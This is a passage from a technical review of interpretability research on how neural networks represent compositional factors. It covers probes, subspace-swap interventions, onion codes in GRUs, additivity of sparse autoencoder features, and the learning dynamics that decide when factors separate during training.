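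Like synonyms, different vectors in a network's hidden states can encode the same change. Suppose that changing the action adds (1, 0) to the hidden state for two of four objects and (0, 1) for the other two, and that the objects differ only along axes perpendicular to these two. Of the six pairs of difference vectors, two have a cosine of 1 and four have a cosine of 0, so the parallelism score is 0.33. The additive model counts half of the action-related variance as interaction. Yet the sum of the first two coordinates identifies the action for every object, and a probe trained on any three objects can learn this sum and classify the action for the fourth without error.

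## Testing a factor by changing the hidden state

A linear probe can read a factor from the hidden state even if the rest of the network does not use that factor. Suppose two units are both 1 when an object is yellow and −1 when it is red, and the network names the colour using only the first unit. A probe on the second unit is perfectly accurate, but changing that unit never changes the network's answer.

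An intervention tests whether the network uses what a probe finds. For example, a researcher could run the simulated robot network on two scenes, "push left yellow banana" (the target) and "push right red ring" (the source). Just before the network starts its description, the researcher replaces the colour part of the target's hidden state with the colour part of the source's. If the network uses that part for colour and nothing else, it should now produce "push left red banana". If the sentence stays the same, the network doesn't use that part. If the action or the object changes too, that part contains more than colour.

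Disabling a cluster of units, as Yang and colleagues did, shows that a task depends on those units. Swapping in part of a hidden state from another run of the same network also tests what that part represents, because the hypothesis predicts a specific new output. Soulos and colleagues made similar edits, but took their replacement vectors from a fitted approximation.

### Searching for the right subspace

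The hard part is finding which part of the hidden state to swap. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network of two units that reports whether two inputs are both 1:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

A positive output means "yes", and the network answers every input correctly. The target input is (0, 1), with hidden state (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input is (1, 1), with hidden state (0.60, 1.28). If h₁ carried the first input and h₂ the second, copying h₁ from source to target would change the answer to "yes". But the new state (0.60, 0.94) gives an output of −0.26, so the answer is still "no".

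The guess fails because the weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees. Undoing the rotation returns the two states to (0, 1) and (1, 1). Swapping the first coordinate and reapplying the rotation gives an output of 0.08, so the answer is "yes", as predicted.

Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation R from data. It runs the network on many pairs of inputs and computes

h′ = Rᵀ[D R h_source + (I − D) R h_target]

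where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each rotated coordinate that belongs to the variable and a 0 for the others. The network continues from h′, and training adjusts R until the output matches the prediction of a hypothesised program, such as "same action and object, new colour". The network's own weights stay frozen. The researcher can try several sizes for the subspace, or learn the size along with the rotation, as in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023). The final score is the interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short, which is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for all variables means that every possible intervention has the same effect in the program and the network.

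Geiger and colleagues tested the method on feedforward networks that received four objects and reported whether the two pairs matched in kind (both equal or both unequal). With a learned rotation, the best swap accuracy for a program that computes the two equalities separately was 100%. Swapping whole units reached at most 73%. For a program that stores the identity of the first object, no learned rotation exceeded 55% (chance is about 50%). These figures are the best of three runs and come from the data used to fit the rotation, so they are somewhat inflated.

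A perfect score can be misleading about what a subspace contains. In the language model BERT, the researchers found a subspace with 100% swap accuracy that seemed to encode whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "car". A second search inside that subspace split it into two parts, one for the identity of each word, with an accuracy of up to 98%. The model had evidently stored the two words there rather than the relation between them. The same second search on the equality networks found no trace of the individual objects.

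Swap accuracy, like probe accuracy, needs an untrained baseline. In random networks, the search could not raise swap accuracy above chance when the hidden layer was small, but it could when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input.

### Number variables in recurrent networks

In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) used this method on networks trained to match a quantity. Each network received between 1 and 20 item symbols, then a trigger symbol, and had to produce the same number of response symbols before an end symbol. One version of the task had three kinds of item symbol and a separate response symbol, while another used the same symbol for items and responses. The training data contained no number labels for the quantities.

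The researchers compared two programs. The first keeps a single count, which goes up with every item and down with every response, and a "phase" variable that records whether the trigger has appeared. The second counts items and responses separately and stops when the two counts are equal. Suppose the target has read two items and the source one, and the researchers replace the target's single count with the source's. If the target then reads two more items, it should give three responses under the first program, instead of four.

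The table shows the swap accuracy for the first program's single count and for the second program's count of items. All the networks had 128 units and solved the task more than 99% of the time. The rows labelled "linear" come from a more flexible search, in which the directions for different variables don't have to be perpendicular.

| Network and search | Single count, separate symbols | Single count, same symbol | Item count, separate symbols | Item count, same symbol |
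|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, rotation | 94.6% | 37.0% | 48.1% | 25.0% |
| GRU, linear | 99.1% | 99.1% | 91.7% | 97.4% |
| LSTM, rotation | 99.3% | 95.8% | 54.2% | 86.0% |
| LSTM, linear | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With separate symbols, the rotation search clearly favours the single count. Some swaps paired a sequence still in the item phase with one already in the response phase, so high accuracy means that the count has much the same code in both phases. A compositional representation requires this kind of reuse. The networks had also never trained on sequences with 4, 9, 14 or 17 items, but this is a mild test because they counted through those numbers on the way to larger ones.

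In some respects the count behaved like a discrete variable. In a 20-unit LSTM, the position along the count direction moved in steps of nearly equal size, one for each symbol. But in a 128-unit GRU, swap accuracy declined smoothly as the numbers grew and as the difference between the two counts increased. If the variable were fully discrete, errors would not depend on the values involved. Grant and colleagues therefore call the variables "graded". The term describes how swaps fail and leaves open whether the hidden states have gaps between them. Small numbers were more common both in training and in the swaps used to fit the rotation, so the decline may come partly from the analysis.

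Two units of the 20-unit LSTM closely followed the count, but swapping both gave the predicted output only 39.9% of the time.

### Comparison with the PCA plots

For a GRU trained with separate symbols, a plot of the first two principal components fits the swap results. The states move along a line as the items arrive, jump sideways at the trigger, and return along a parallel line. We would expect this pattern if the hidden state held a count that goes up and then down, with a separate direction for the phase.

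In the plot for a GRU trained with the same symbol, the state jumps at the trigger to the start of a parallel line, then moves along it in the same direction as before, at a speed that depends on the number of items. Neither program works this way, so Grant and colleagues wrote a third to imitate the plot, in which a progress variable advances in larger steps when there are fewer items. This mechanism was plausible, but the interventions only partly supported it. Its swap accuracy was 58.1% with a rotation and 89.4% with a linear search, compared with 99.1% for the single count under a linear search.

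The linear search does better than a rotation because a code can be additive without having perpendicular directions. In an earlier example, changing the action added (1, 0) and changing the object added (3, 1), so changing both moved (0, 0) to (4, 1). Swapping only the action from (4, 1) into (0, 0) should give (1, 0). Swapping the first coordinate gives (4, 0) instead, because that coordinate also includes part of the object's shift. No other pair of perpendicular axes gives exact swaps either. A linear search can use (1, 0) and (3, 1) as its axes and swap only the component along (1, 0).

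This flexibility makes it harder to tell programs apart. In the same-symbol GRUs, the linear search scored 99.1% for the single count and 97.4% for the item count, although the two programs differ. Grant and colleagues note that the single count is the difference between the item and response counts, so a linear map can build one from the others. They do not conclude that these GRUs have separate variables for count and phase.

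The researchers also tested two-layer transformers, where the swap accuracy for the single count was only 11% to 13%. In one type, replacing the entire first-layer state at a step with the state from another sequence left the later output unchanged in about 96% of trials. These transformers work out the answer again at each step from the earlier symbols instead of carrying a running count forward.

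### Codes that store position by magnitude

Even a linear search assumes that each variable has its own directions. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes GRUs that violate this assumption. The networks read up to nine symbols from a set of 30 and had to repeat them in order. The smallest ones, with 48 and 64 units, used nearly the same directions for a given symbol in every position and marked the position by the size of the symbol's contribution.

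The idea works even in one dimension. Suppose the first symbol contributes +1 if it is A and −1 if it is B, and the second contributes +0.4 or −0.4 in the same way. The strings AA, AB, BA and BB then have the values 1.4, 0.6, −0.6 and −1.4. The sign of the value gives the first symbol. Subtracting that symbol's contribution leaves +0.4 or −0.4, and the sign of this remainder gives the second symbol. Csordás and colleagues call such codes "onion representations" because the network peels off one layer at a time. It can do this because it receives each symbol it produces as its next input.

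This code is additive, since changing the second symbol from B to A adds 0.8 whatever the first symbol is. But the strings, sorted by value, end in B, A, B and A, so no single threshold can identify the second symbol and a linear probe fails. A swap also fails, because the two symbols share the only axis. Additive structure therefore doesn't guarantee that each factor has its own subspace. The "non-linear" in the paper's title refers to how the code must be read, which requires identifying the larger contributions first.

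To edit such a code, Csordás and colleagues learned a vector E for each symbol and a scale s_j for each position j. They replaced one symbol with another by computing

h′ = h + s_j ⊙ (E_new − E_old), s_j = gγʲ + βj + b

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors unit by unit, and g, γ, β and b are learned numbers for each unit. They compared these edits with swaps of linear subspaces, first with one subspace for each position and then with one for each pair of neighbouring symbols. An intervention counted as correct only if the whole output sequence was right.

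| Units in the GRU | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap, one subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Swap, one subspace per pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Edit by magnitude | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

All the networks repeated at least 95% of sequences correctly, so the zeros do not reflect a failure to learn the task. Swaps by pair were 95% accurate in 64-unit GRUs trained without their own output as input, so the linear search can work in small networks too. In the original 64-unit networks, a linear probe for the whole sequence scored 1%, a small non-linear network scored 4%, and a probe that removed symbols one at a time scored 97%.

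The behavior of the networks' gates supports this explanation. In a 64-unit GRU, the gates that admit new input closed gradually and together as the sequence went on, so later symbols made smaller contributions. In a 1,024-unit GRU, different gates closed sharply at different positions, which kept the symbols in separate units.

The edit by magnitude also worked on the largest networks, where linear swaps worked at least as well. Csordás and colleagues think the edit's scales could imitate the sharp gates closely enough. A successful intervention can therefore fit more than one account of the code. The finding is also limited to GRUs on a simple task. A code of this kind suits a network that recalls symbols in order, but not one that may need any symbol at any time.

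### Edits that use dormant pathways

A swap can produce the predicted output by a route the network does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) shows this with a network with three hidden units. In a version with simple numbers, the input is x, the hidden units are h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. Only the third unit normally carries x to the output. The first is not connected to the output, and the second is connected but is always 0.

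Suppose x is 1 in the target and 5 in the source, so the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping along the direction halfway between the first two units changes the target to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had swapped the third unit. The difference in the first unit has activated the second, which is 0 in every normal run.

To check for this, Makelov and colleagues propose removing the disconnected part of the direction and repeating the swap. In the example, this leaves only the second unit, which is 0 in both runs, so the effect disappears. They also propose measuring how much the remaining part varies across normal examples, since a dormant part hardly varies. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a swap along one direction never moves the state further than the distance between target and source, so limiting the size of the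 edit would not help.

That paper also discusses a case from Makelov and colleagues' experiments on a language model. Swapping along one direction in a layer reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 46.7%, whereas swapping the whole layer scored −8% on the same measure. A larger effect from the part than from the whole is suspicious, but it can't alone settle whether a direction is genuine, because the direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted as genuine also had a larger effect than swapping the whole state at its site. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that effects through such pathways can still be meaningful.

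### Maps that fit any program

The onion codes suggest that researchers should allow non-linear maps. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes alignment search with any learnable, invertible function in place of the rotation. Sutter and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that this is risky, because sufficiently complex maps reached near-perfect swap accuracy in all their models, including ones that could not solve the task. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's performance.

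If each of the 216 combinations in the robot task has its own hidden state, a flexible enough map can assign each state its action, object and colour like a lookup table. Swapping the colour then means moving to the state listed for the new combination, which produces the right sentence. This works even if the states are in random positions, so a perfect score from such a map, like high probe accuracy on familiar combinations, is no evidence of a compositional code. A fairer test would withhold some combinations while fitting the map and then try swaps that should produce them, because a lookup table has no entries for those combinations.

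This objection applies less to the edits by Csordás and colleagues. For a 64-unit GRU, their method has 2,176 adjustable numbers (30 symbol vectors and four sets of scales), compared with 2,016 for a rotation alone. The symbol vectors must also work in every position. When the researchers prevented the scale from decaying with position, accuracy fell from 87% to 21%.

### Do the effects of features add up?

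All the interventions so far start with a variable chosen by the researcher. A sparse autoencoder instead learns candidate variables from the model's activity. It is a separate network trained to approximate that activity as a sum of feature directions, only a few of which are active at a time. The features' effects on the model's output need not add up in the same way, because the later layers are non-linear.

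Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how far they do. For each prompt they took the 16 most active features, removed random subsets, and left the rest of the activity unchanged. After each removal they recorded one number, such as the model's preference for the right name over a wrong one. They then fitted an additive model, in which each feature i that remains in the subset S contributes a fixed amount θ_i:

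â(S) = θ₀ + Σ_{i in S} θ_i

The additivity residual is the share of output variance that this model leaves unexplained on new subsets. Across three language models and six tasks, its median ranged from 1.5% to 8.2%, so the effects were largely additive.

A low residual alone is weak evidence for the features, because a perfectly linear output would be additive in any coordinates. Ma and colleagues therefore compared the features with random rotations. Each rotation mixed the 16 contributions into 16 new ones with the same total, within the same subspace. When every contribution has an even chance of removal, the edited states also have the same mean and covariance before and after rotation, so the two sets of edits don't simply differ in size.

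The features had a lower median residual than the rotations in all 18 settings. The gap was widest for choosing gendered pronouns in Mistral-7B (2.4% against 14.1%). For number comparison in the same model, there was almost no gap (6.5% against 6.6%), and the features had a lower residual than the typical rotation on only 54% of prompts. The later layers therefore respond differently to the learned directions than to arbitrary mixtures, but the size of the difference depends on the task.

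Adding a term for each pair of features improved predictions in every setting, raising the average rank correlation between predicted and actual effects from 0.978 to 0.996. When the researchers removed only half of each contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine settings, as expected for any smooth function over a smaller range. Some of the additivity may therefore come from the modest size of the edits.

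Effects were much less additive when Ma and colleagues added features to steer a model. They took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B and measured accuracy on 1,400 exam questions under 1,024 combinations of the directions. The additive model left 64% of the variance unexplained, and adding pairwise terms reduced this to 39%. Each direction acted at a different layer, so an early edit changed the activity that later edits had to modify.

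## How structure develops in training and why factors differ

Most of the evidence so far comes from networks that had finished training, so it doesn't show when their structure appeared. Muškardin and colleagues followed a few networks through training and found that clusters became less ambiguous as accuracy rose. But their score averages over the whole network, so it doesn't show whether some distinctions appear before others. For one simplified kind of network, a formula gives the time when each distinction appears.

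### Learning one mode at a time

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) analyzes how a network with one hidden layer and no activation function learns. The hidden state is h = W₁x and the output is W₂h, and training changes both weight matrices to reduce the squared error. A single matrix could compute the same outputs, but with two, how fast each one changes depends on the current size of the other's weights, which alters the time course of learning.

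The theory splits the correlations between inputs and outputs into modes. Each mode links a contrast between items to a pattern of output features. In one example, a network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. One mode contrasts the animals with the plants and goes with the feature "can move", while a weaker mode contrasts the bird with the fish. The strength s of a mode is its singular value, which measures how much of the correlation the mode carries. If a is the amount of a mode that the network has learned so far, then

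da/dt = (2/τ) a(s − a)

where τ is a time constant that depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. Growth is slow while a is small, speeds up as a increases, and slows again near s. From a starting value a₀, the solution is

a(t) = sE / (E − 1 + s/a₀), with E = exp(2st/τ)

With a₀ = 0.001, a mode of strength 3 is half learned at about 1.33τ and a mode of strength 1 at about 3.45τ. The stronger mode goes from 10% to 90% learned between 0.97τ and 1.70τ, by which time the weaker one is only 3% learned. Both modes grow continuously, but a plot of the network's progress looks like two steps. Smaller starting weights delay each rise without making it last longer, so the steps look sharper.

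By contrast, if a network has a single table of weights that start near zero, it has learned a fraction 1 − exp(−t/τ) of every mode by time t. All modes are therefore half learned at 0.69τ, whatever their strength.

The network can also get temporarily worse at predicting a particular output. While it is learning the contrast between animals and plants, it increasingly predicts that a salmon can fly, because the canary, which is also an animal, can fly. This prediction weakens once the network learns to separate the bird from the fish. So a temporary drop in accuracy during training doesn't mean the network has lost any structure.

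### From overlap to clusters without a jump

The theory also gives the hidden state, up to an arbitrary rotation. An item's position along a mode is √a(t) times a fixed number for that item.

Suppose there are two actions and two objects, and all four combinations are equally common. The action determines nine features of the output and the object determines one, and every feature is +1 or −1. With inputs scaled as the theory assumes, a factor that determines n features forms a mode of strength √n, so the action has strength 3 and the object has strength 1. Each factor has its own axis in the hidden state, with its two values at +√a and −√a.

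| Time | Action learned | Object learned | Distance between actions | Distance between objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1τ | 12% | 1% | 1.19 | 0.17 |
| 2τ | 98% | 5% | 3.43 | 0.46 |
| 3τ | 100% | 29% | 3.46 | 1.07 |
| 4τ | 100% | 75% | 3.46 | 1.73 |
| 5τ | 100% | 96% | 3.46 | 1.96 |

Suppose that single trials scatter around these positions by 0.3. At 2τ, the actions form two clear clusters while the objects overlap. At 5τ, there are four clusters, one for each combination. The positions changed gradually in between, and the interaction was zero the whole time. A researcher who stopped training at 2τ would find clusters for one factor and graded structure for the other, and might mistake this for a lasting difference. The action would also have 57 times as much variance as the object, compared with three times at the end of training, so an early snapshot exaggerates the variance bias that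 affects PCA plots.

The formulas assume small starting weights and uncorrelated inputs, and the network is linear and feedforward. Saxe and colleagues show that a non-linear network in an earlier simulation developed similarly. It separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items. The additive code in the table doesn't guarantee compositional generalization. Every combination in this example has its own input unit, so the weights for a combination left out of training would keep their random starting values.

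### When the training data determine a composition

Modes describe outputs that the network practises, whereas a new combination is by definition one that it has not practised. Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, applies a similar analysis to such cases. The networks learn facts about entities in artificial worlds. Every entity a has a learned position x_a, and every relation r has a learned displacement, which should carry the first entity in a fact to the second:

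x_a + r = x_b

In these worlds, one step of relation z always leads to the same place as a step of x followed by a step of y. The network has to learn this law, r_z = r_x + r_y, from examples.

Some sets of examples don't determine the law. Suppose a network is trained on the facts that x leads from a to b, y leads from b to c, and z leads from p to q. If nothing else fixes the positions of p and q, r_z can take any value, because the position of q can change to fit it. The network can fit every training fact and still be wrong about where z leads from a. If the training facts also include that z leads from a to c, then r_z has to equal r_x + r_y.

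When the facts do determine a law, its error in the simplest networks is a sum of shrinking terms:

error(t) = Σ_k c_k exp(−λ_k t/τ)

Each λ_k measures how strongly the facts constrain one mixture of positions and displacements, and c_k is that mixture's share of the law's initial error. Laws that depend mainly on weakly constrained mixtures take longer to learn.

Rydel tested this on worlds with 16 laws, some supported by more facts or more frequent ones. In networks that learned the positions and displacements directly, the median time until a law worked on unseen facts ranged from 4,000 to 21,438 passes through the data. The theory predicted these times from the starting weights alone, with a median error of zero at the resolution of the measurements. In networks that built the positions from three tables of weights, the range was only 1,125 to 1,400, so depth doesn't always spread learning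 out. The single-table network of Saxe and colleagues learned all modes together because its inputs were uncorrelated, while in Rydel's worlds the facts constrained some mixtures more than others.

In another experiment, one added fact settled a previously undetermined law. After 2,000 further passes, the networks answered 77% to 100% of unseen questions correctly, depending on depth. Matched networks that continued training without it stayed between 3% and 11%. A single fact that joined two separately learned structures eventually enabled networks to make nearly all of 80 new comparisons correctly, but the simplest networks took a median of 24,082 passes to get 72 right. Most of these networks also temporarily lost at least one fact they had already learned.

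The smallest training set in the 2021 Hamburg study had a similar gap because it did not separate direction from object. More training on the same examples could not have closed that gap. Rydel's formulas don't apply to that network because they cover linear models in which composition is addition from the start and only the agreement between displacements has to be learned.

### Gradual parts and abrupt wholes

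Whole-sentence scoring, which lowered the Hamburg accuracies, can also make learning look more sudden than it is. If a sentence has three words and errors are independent, 50% accuracy per word gives 12.5% accuracy per sentence, 80% gives 51%, and 95% gives 86%. Sentence accuracy therefore rises almost sevenfold while word accuracy less than doubles.

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) described this effect in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Each instruction specified a shape, a colour and a size, with two options for each. The model trained on one basic combination and on three others that each changed a single property. It learned rough shapes and sizes by about the fourth pass through the data, but until about the tenth pass it drew nearly everything in red, the most common colour in training. It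 learned to produce new combinations with two changed properties at around pass 20, and the one with all three changed at around pass 40.

The score for an image was the product of three probabilities, one for each property. It rose suddenly for the combination with three changes, while the average of the three rose smoothly. Colour was the last property to improve and held the product down until then. Okawa and colleagues illustrate the effect with a formula. If a network acquires each of n abilities with probability p at every step and never loses one, the probability that it has all of them after t steps is

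(1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

For p = 0.1, this probability passes 90% after 22 steps for one ability, 32 for three and 44 for ten. The formula assumes that all abilities are equally hard, so it fits poorly with an experiment in which colour took much longer to learn than the rest. The measurements also come from the finished images, so they don't show whether the internal representation of colour appeared suddenly.

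In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and Lee (2024) examined the internal activity of generative models trained on artificial data. Intervening on that activity could change a property of the output earlier in training than ordinary instructions could. The order in which the models learned properties depended on a feature of the data that the paper calls "concept signal".

### Factors that separate before they should

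Transformers can also find separate factors in data when the input symbols don't show them. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined the outputs of five independent random processes into single symbols. Three processes had three possible outputs each and two had four, giving 3³ × 4² = 432 symbols. The transformer saw only an arbitrary number for each symbol and was trained to predict the next symbol.

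To predict well, the network has to track what the past symbols reveal about the hidden state of each of the five processes. This takes two numbers per process, so a representation with a separate part for each process needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions. A joint representation, which could store any dependence between the processes, needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242. The two are equally accurate if the processes remain independent given the past symbols.

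The number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance fell from about 100 before training to 11, while a joint representation would have needed 135. Directions for different processes also became nearly perpendicular. Wider transformers, with room for all 242 dimensions, gave similar results. Within the part for each process, the predicted states form detailed fractal patterns, so the researchers tested for separate subspaces rather than one compact cluster per value.

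They then made the separate representation inaccurate by replacing a proportion ε of the symbols with random ones. If a symbol is very unlikely given the past of the first process, it is probably noise, and the network should also ignore what the symbol seems to reveal about the other four. The best estimates for the five processes therefore depend on one another, and only a joint representation can store them exactly. Even so, the transformers' representations reached about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps at every level of ε. At higher noise levels, the representations later expanded into more dimensions and the predictions improved.

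Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias toward separate factors. Varying ε makes this a stronger test than watching a single network, but correlations in the data could also explain the result. If the individual processes leave stronger correlations than the dependencies between them do, the theory of Saxe and colleagues predicts that the network will learn the separate parts first. The 95% criterion could also miss a joint component with little variance, as in the earlier example of a small interaction on which the output depends.

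Recurrent networks gave less clear results. Linear regressions could recover all five processes from their hidden states. In small ordinary recurrent networks, 10 principal components explained 95% of the variance. In larger ones, the variance was spread more smoothly over the components, and LSTMs showed this smoother spread at smaller sizes than ordinary recurrent networks did. All the networks were still closer to the separate representation than to the joint one.

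### Comparing movement instead of shape

To follow development across many networks, researchers need a measure of similarity that doesn't depend on which unit does what. Procrustes analysis rotates one set of hidden states to fit another as closely as possible. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether states that are similar in one network are also similar in the other. Neither method uses the order in which the states occur. Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) fits a linear rule to each network that predicts its next state from a series of past states, and then compares the two rules.

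In *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024) tested the three measures on a compound task made from simpler ones, such as waiting before a choice and choosing the weaker stimulus. They trained 72 recurrent networks with different settings under each of several conditions. The reference networks learned the compound task freely. Others first practised some or all of its components, after which only their input weights could change. Another group had no training.

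Driscoll and colleagues found that networks reuse the dynamics of component tasks. If so, networks trained on every component should most resemble the reference networks, which learned the compound task, followed by networks trained on some components and then untrained networks. DSA ranked the networks in this order, but CKA and Procrustes did not. DSA also showed that as the reference networks learned the compound task, they became more like networks trained on all the components and less like networks trained on none.

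The evidence for gradual emergence is mixed. Among networks that had practised only some of the components, those that had practised more were not steadily more similar to the reference. Guilhot and colleagues instead describe three fairly distinct groups of networks, with no practice, partial practice and full practice. They regard this part of their analysis as exploratory, and because it compares separate networks, it can't show that any one of them developed in steps.

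Networks with more similar dynamics, as measured by DSA, tended to have more similar accuracy, but the relationship was weak and explained 12% of the variation (R² = 0.12). Because the study judged the measures against the expected order, DSA's success supports the measure and the theory of reuse together, and would be weaker evidence for either if the other were in doubt.

### Progress that behaviour does not show

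*Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (Lam-Muir, 2026) compared internal and behavioural development in a recurrent-depth transformer, which applies the same block of four layers several times before it answers. Each question named an entity and a chain of relations, and the answer was the entity at the end of the chain. One network received the questions as abstract symbols and another as English-like sentences.

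The network trained on symbols needed 70 passes through the data to go from two-step to three-step questions, while the one trained on sentences needed 13,055. The sentence network then learned four-step questions in only eight more passes, although it had never answered more than 3 of 40 of them correctly during the 13,055 passes and answered none correctly at the end. It may have built up something useful during those passes, but the accuracy figures can't show whether it did. The experiment also doesn't explain why the two networks differed, because the sentences differed from the symbols in vocabulary, grammar, word order and length all at once.

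Probes found slight traces of the answers to questions that the networks did not yet answer correctly. With symbols, a linear probe gave the right answer 10.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for an untrained network. With sentences, it was right 5.6% of the time, compared with 2.5% for an untrained network, but this was barely above the 4.8% for a baseline that used only how common each answer was. As with any probe, neither result shows that the network used the information.

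Lam-Muir decided against tracking the probe's accuracy throughout training because the probe applied only to questions that the network still got wrong. Questions would drop out as the network learned to answer them, so each measurement would use a different set. A change in accuracy could then come from the change in questions as easily as from a change in the hidden state. No group of questions that covered all the answers stayed eligible across even two successive snapshots.

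A study of the simulated robot network could avoid this problem by using the same test trials, chosen before training, at every snapshot, whether or not the network describes them correctly. Researchers could then plot probe accuracy for action, colour and object across the snapshots and compare the three curves with the network's accuracy on each word.

### Why one factor separates and another does not

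A strong signal makes a factor appear earlier. The Hamburg joint network, which has clusters for action but not for colour, fits this, but the senses differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate signal strength. Okawa and colleagues tested the effect more directly by varying the number of training images of one combination from 0 to 300. About 10 examples of a large blue circle were enough for the model to start learning to change colour, whereas shape had a higher threshold. They measured only the images, but Lampinen and colleagues, who also varied how common a feature was, found that rarer features took up less variance in the hidden states.

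Theory suggests that a signal can be too weak to have any effect. Saxe and colleagues consider a category of K_o objects that tend to share K_f features, within a larger set of N_o objects and N_f features. A feature is present with probability p inside the category and q outside it. The network can learn the category only if

(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f) > 1

With 1,000 objects, 1,600 features and a first term of 1, a category of 40 objects and 40 features scores 1.26, so the network learns it, while one with 30 objects and 30 features scores 0.71, so the network doesn't learn it at all. When the data contained three separate categories above the threshold, the hidden states formed three clusters. These clusters come from the data, because objects within a category have far more in common with one another than with objects outside it.

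The output also has to depend on the factor. In the linear theory, the strength of a mode is a correlation between input and output, so a bright colour that no output depends on has a strength of zero. The digit-string experiments of McCoy and colleagues support this. They changed the task but kept the same kind of input, and position hardly mattered when the task was sorting. The missing left-right direction in the later Hamburg system fits the same pattern, but nobody trained a version whose descriptions mentioned the side for comparison. A factor that the output doesn't depend on can still be visible in the hidden states, because random weights pass on differences in the input even before training.

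A third influence is how freely a factor varies. Okawa and colleagues chose the training combinations so that one element of the instruction was on only for small blue triangles. The model then drew small triangles whenever that element was on, even if the rest of the instruction specified a circle. Adding one of the missing combinations afterwards either failed to fix the error or overwrote what the model had already learned. Correlation seems to do less harm than missing combinations. In the networks of Dorrell and colleagues, missing combinations made single units respond to more than one factor, but correlation did not. Recurrent networks trained on many tasks at once learned reusable directions even for correlated factors.

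### How many tasks use a factor

Those multitask networks come from *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024), which extends Johnston and Fusi's 2023 finding that feedforward networks develop reusable directions when they learn several tasks. In each trial of the 2024 study, the network receives a series of noisy, distorted measurements of a hidden point with D coordinates. It then answers several yes-or-no questions, each about which side of a randomly placed boundary the point is on.

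A network that gives well-judged probabilities for these answers must, in effect, know where the point is. If the noise in each measurement has standard deviation σ and the network has seen t measurements, a probability p of being on the "yes" side corresponds to an estimated distance from the boundary of

(σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Suppose that σ/√t is 0.1 and the boundaries are the two axes of a plane. Probabilities of 84% and 97.7% then put the point 0.1 from one axis and 0.2 from the other, which fixes its position. Without noise, the network could answer "yes" to both questions with certainty, and the answers would reveal only which quarter of the plane the point was in.

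Vafidis and colleagues prove that a network that outputs perfect probabilities must encode an estimate of the point if there are at least D questions and their boundaries face in enough different directions. With the usual output functions, a linear probe can read this estimate, at least approximately. When there are many more questions than coordinates, the directions that encode the coordinates also become perpendicular.

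They tested this by varying the number of questions and the number of coordinates, D. Probes trained on part of the space did badly on the rest when there were fewer questions than coordinates, and much better once there were at least as many. The improvement was abrupt for small D and more gradual for large D. In recurrent networks, the directions approached right angles only when there were many questions, while in transformers they reached right angles as soon as the number of questions matched D. Training with more noise also helped. Three questions with extra noise worked about as well as twelve with less, although the networks made more mistakes in training.

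The networks had trained on the whole space, so only the probes faced unfamiliar parts of it. The result also does not explain why a network would treat action and colour as its factors. If a probe can read two perpendicular directions in a plane, it can read any rotated pair just as well. Random boundaries favour no particular pair, so any preference would have to come from tasks that depend on only one factor. The networks also answered all the questions on every trial, whereas those of Yang and colleagues performed one task at a time. Vafidis and colleagues argue that performing one task at a time is less likely to produce separate directions.

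The hidden states in the recurrent networks formed a continuous sheet with stable points throughout. Most units responded to both coordinates. Training on more tasks therefore made the factors easier to separate without producing clusters of states or units. The continuous sheet did not form in a network trained without noise.
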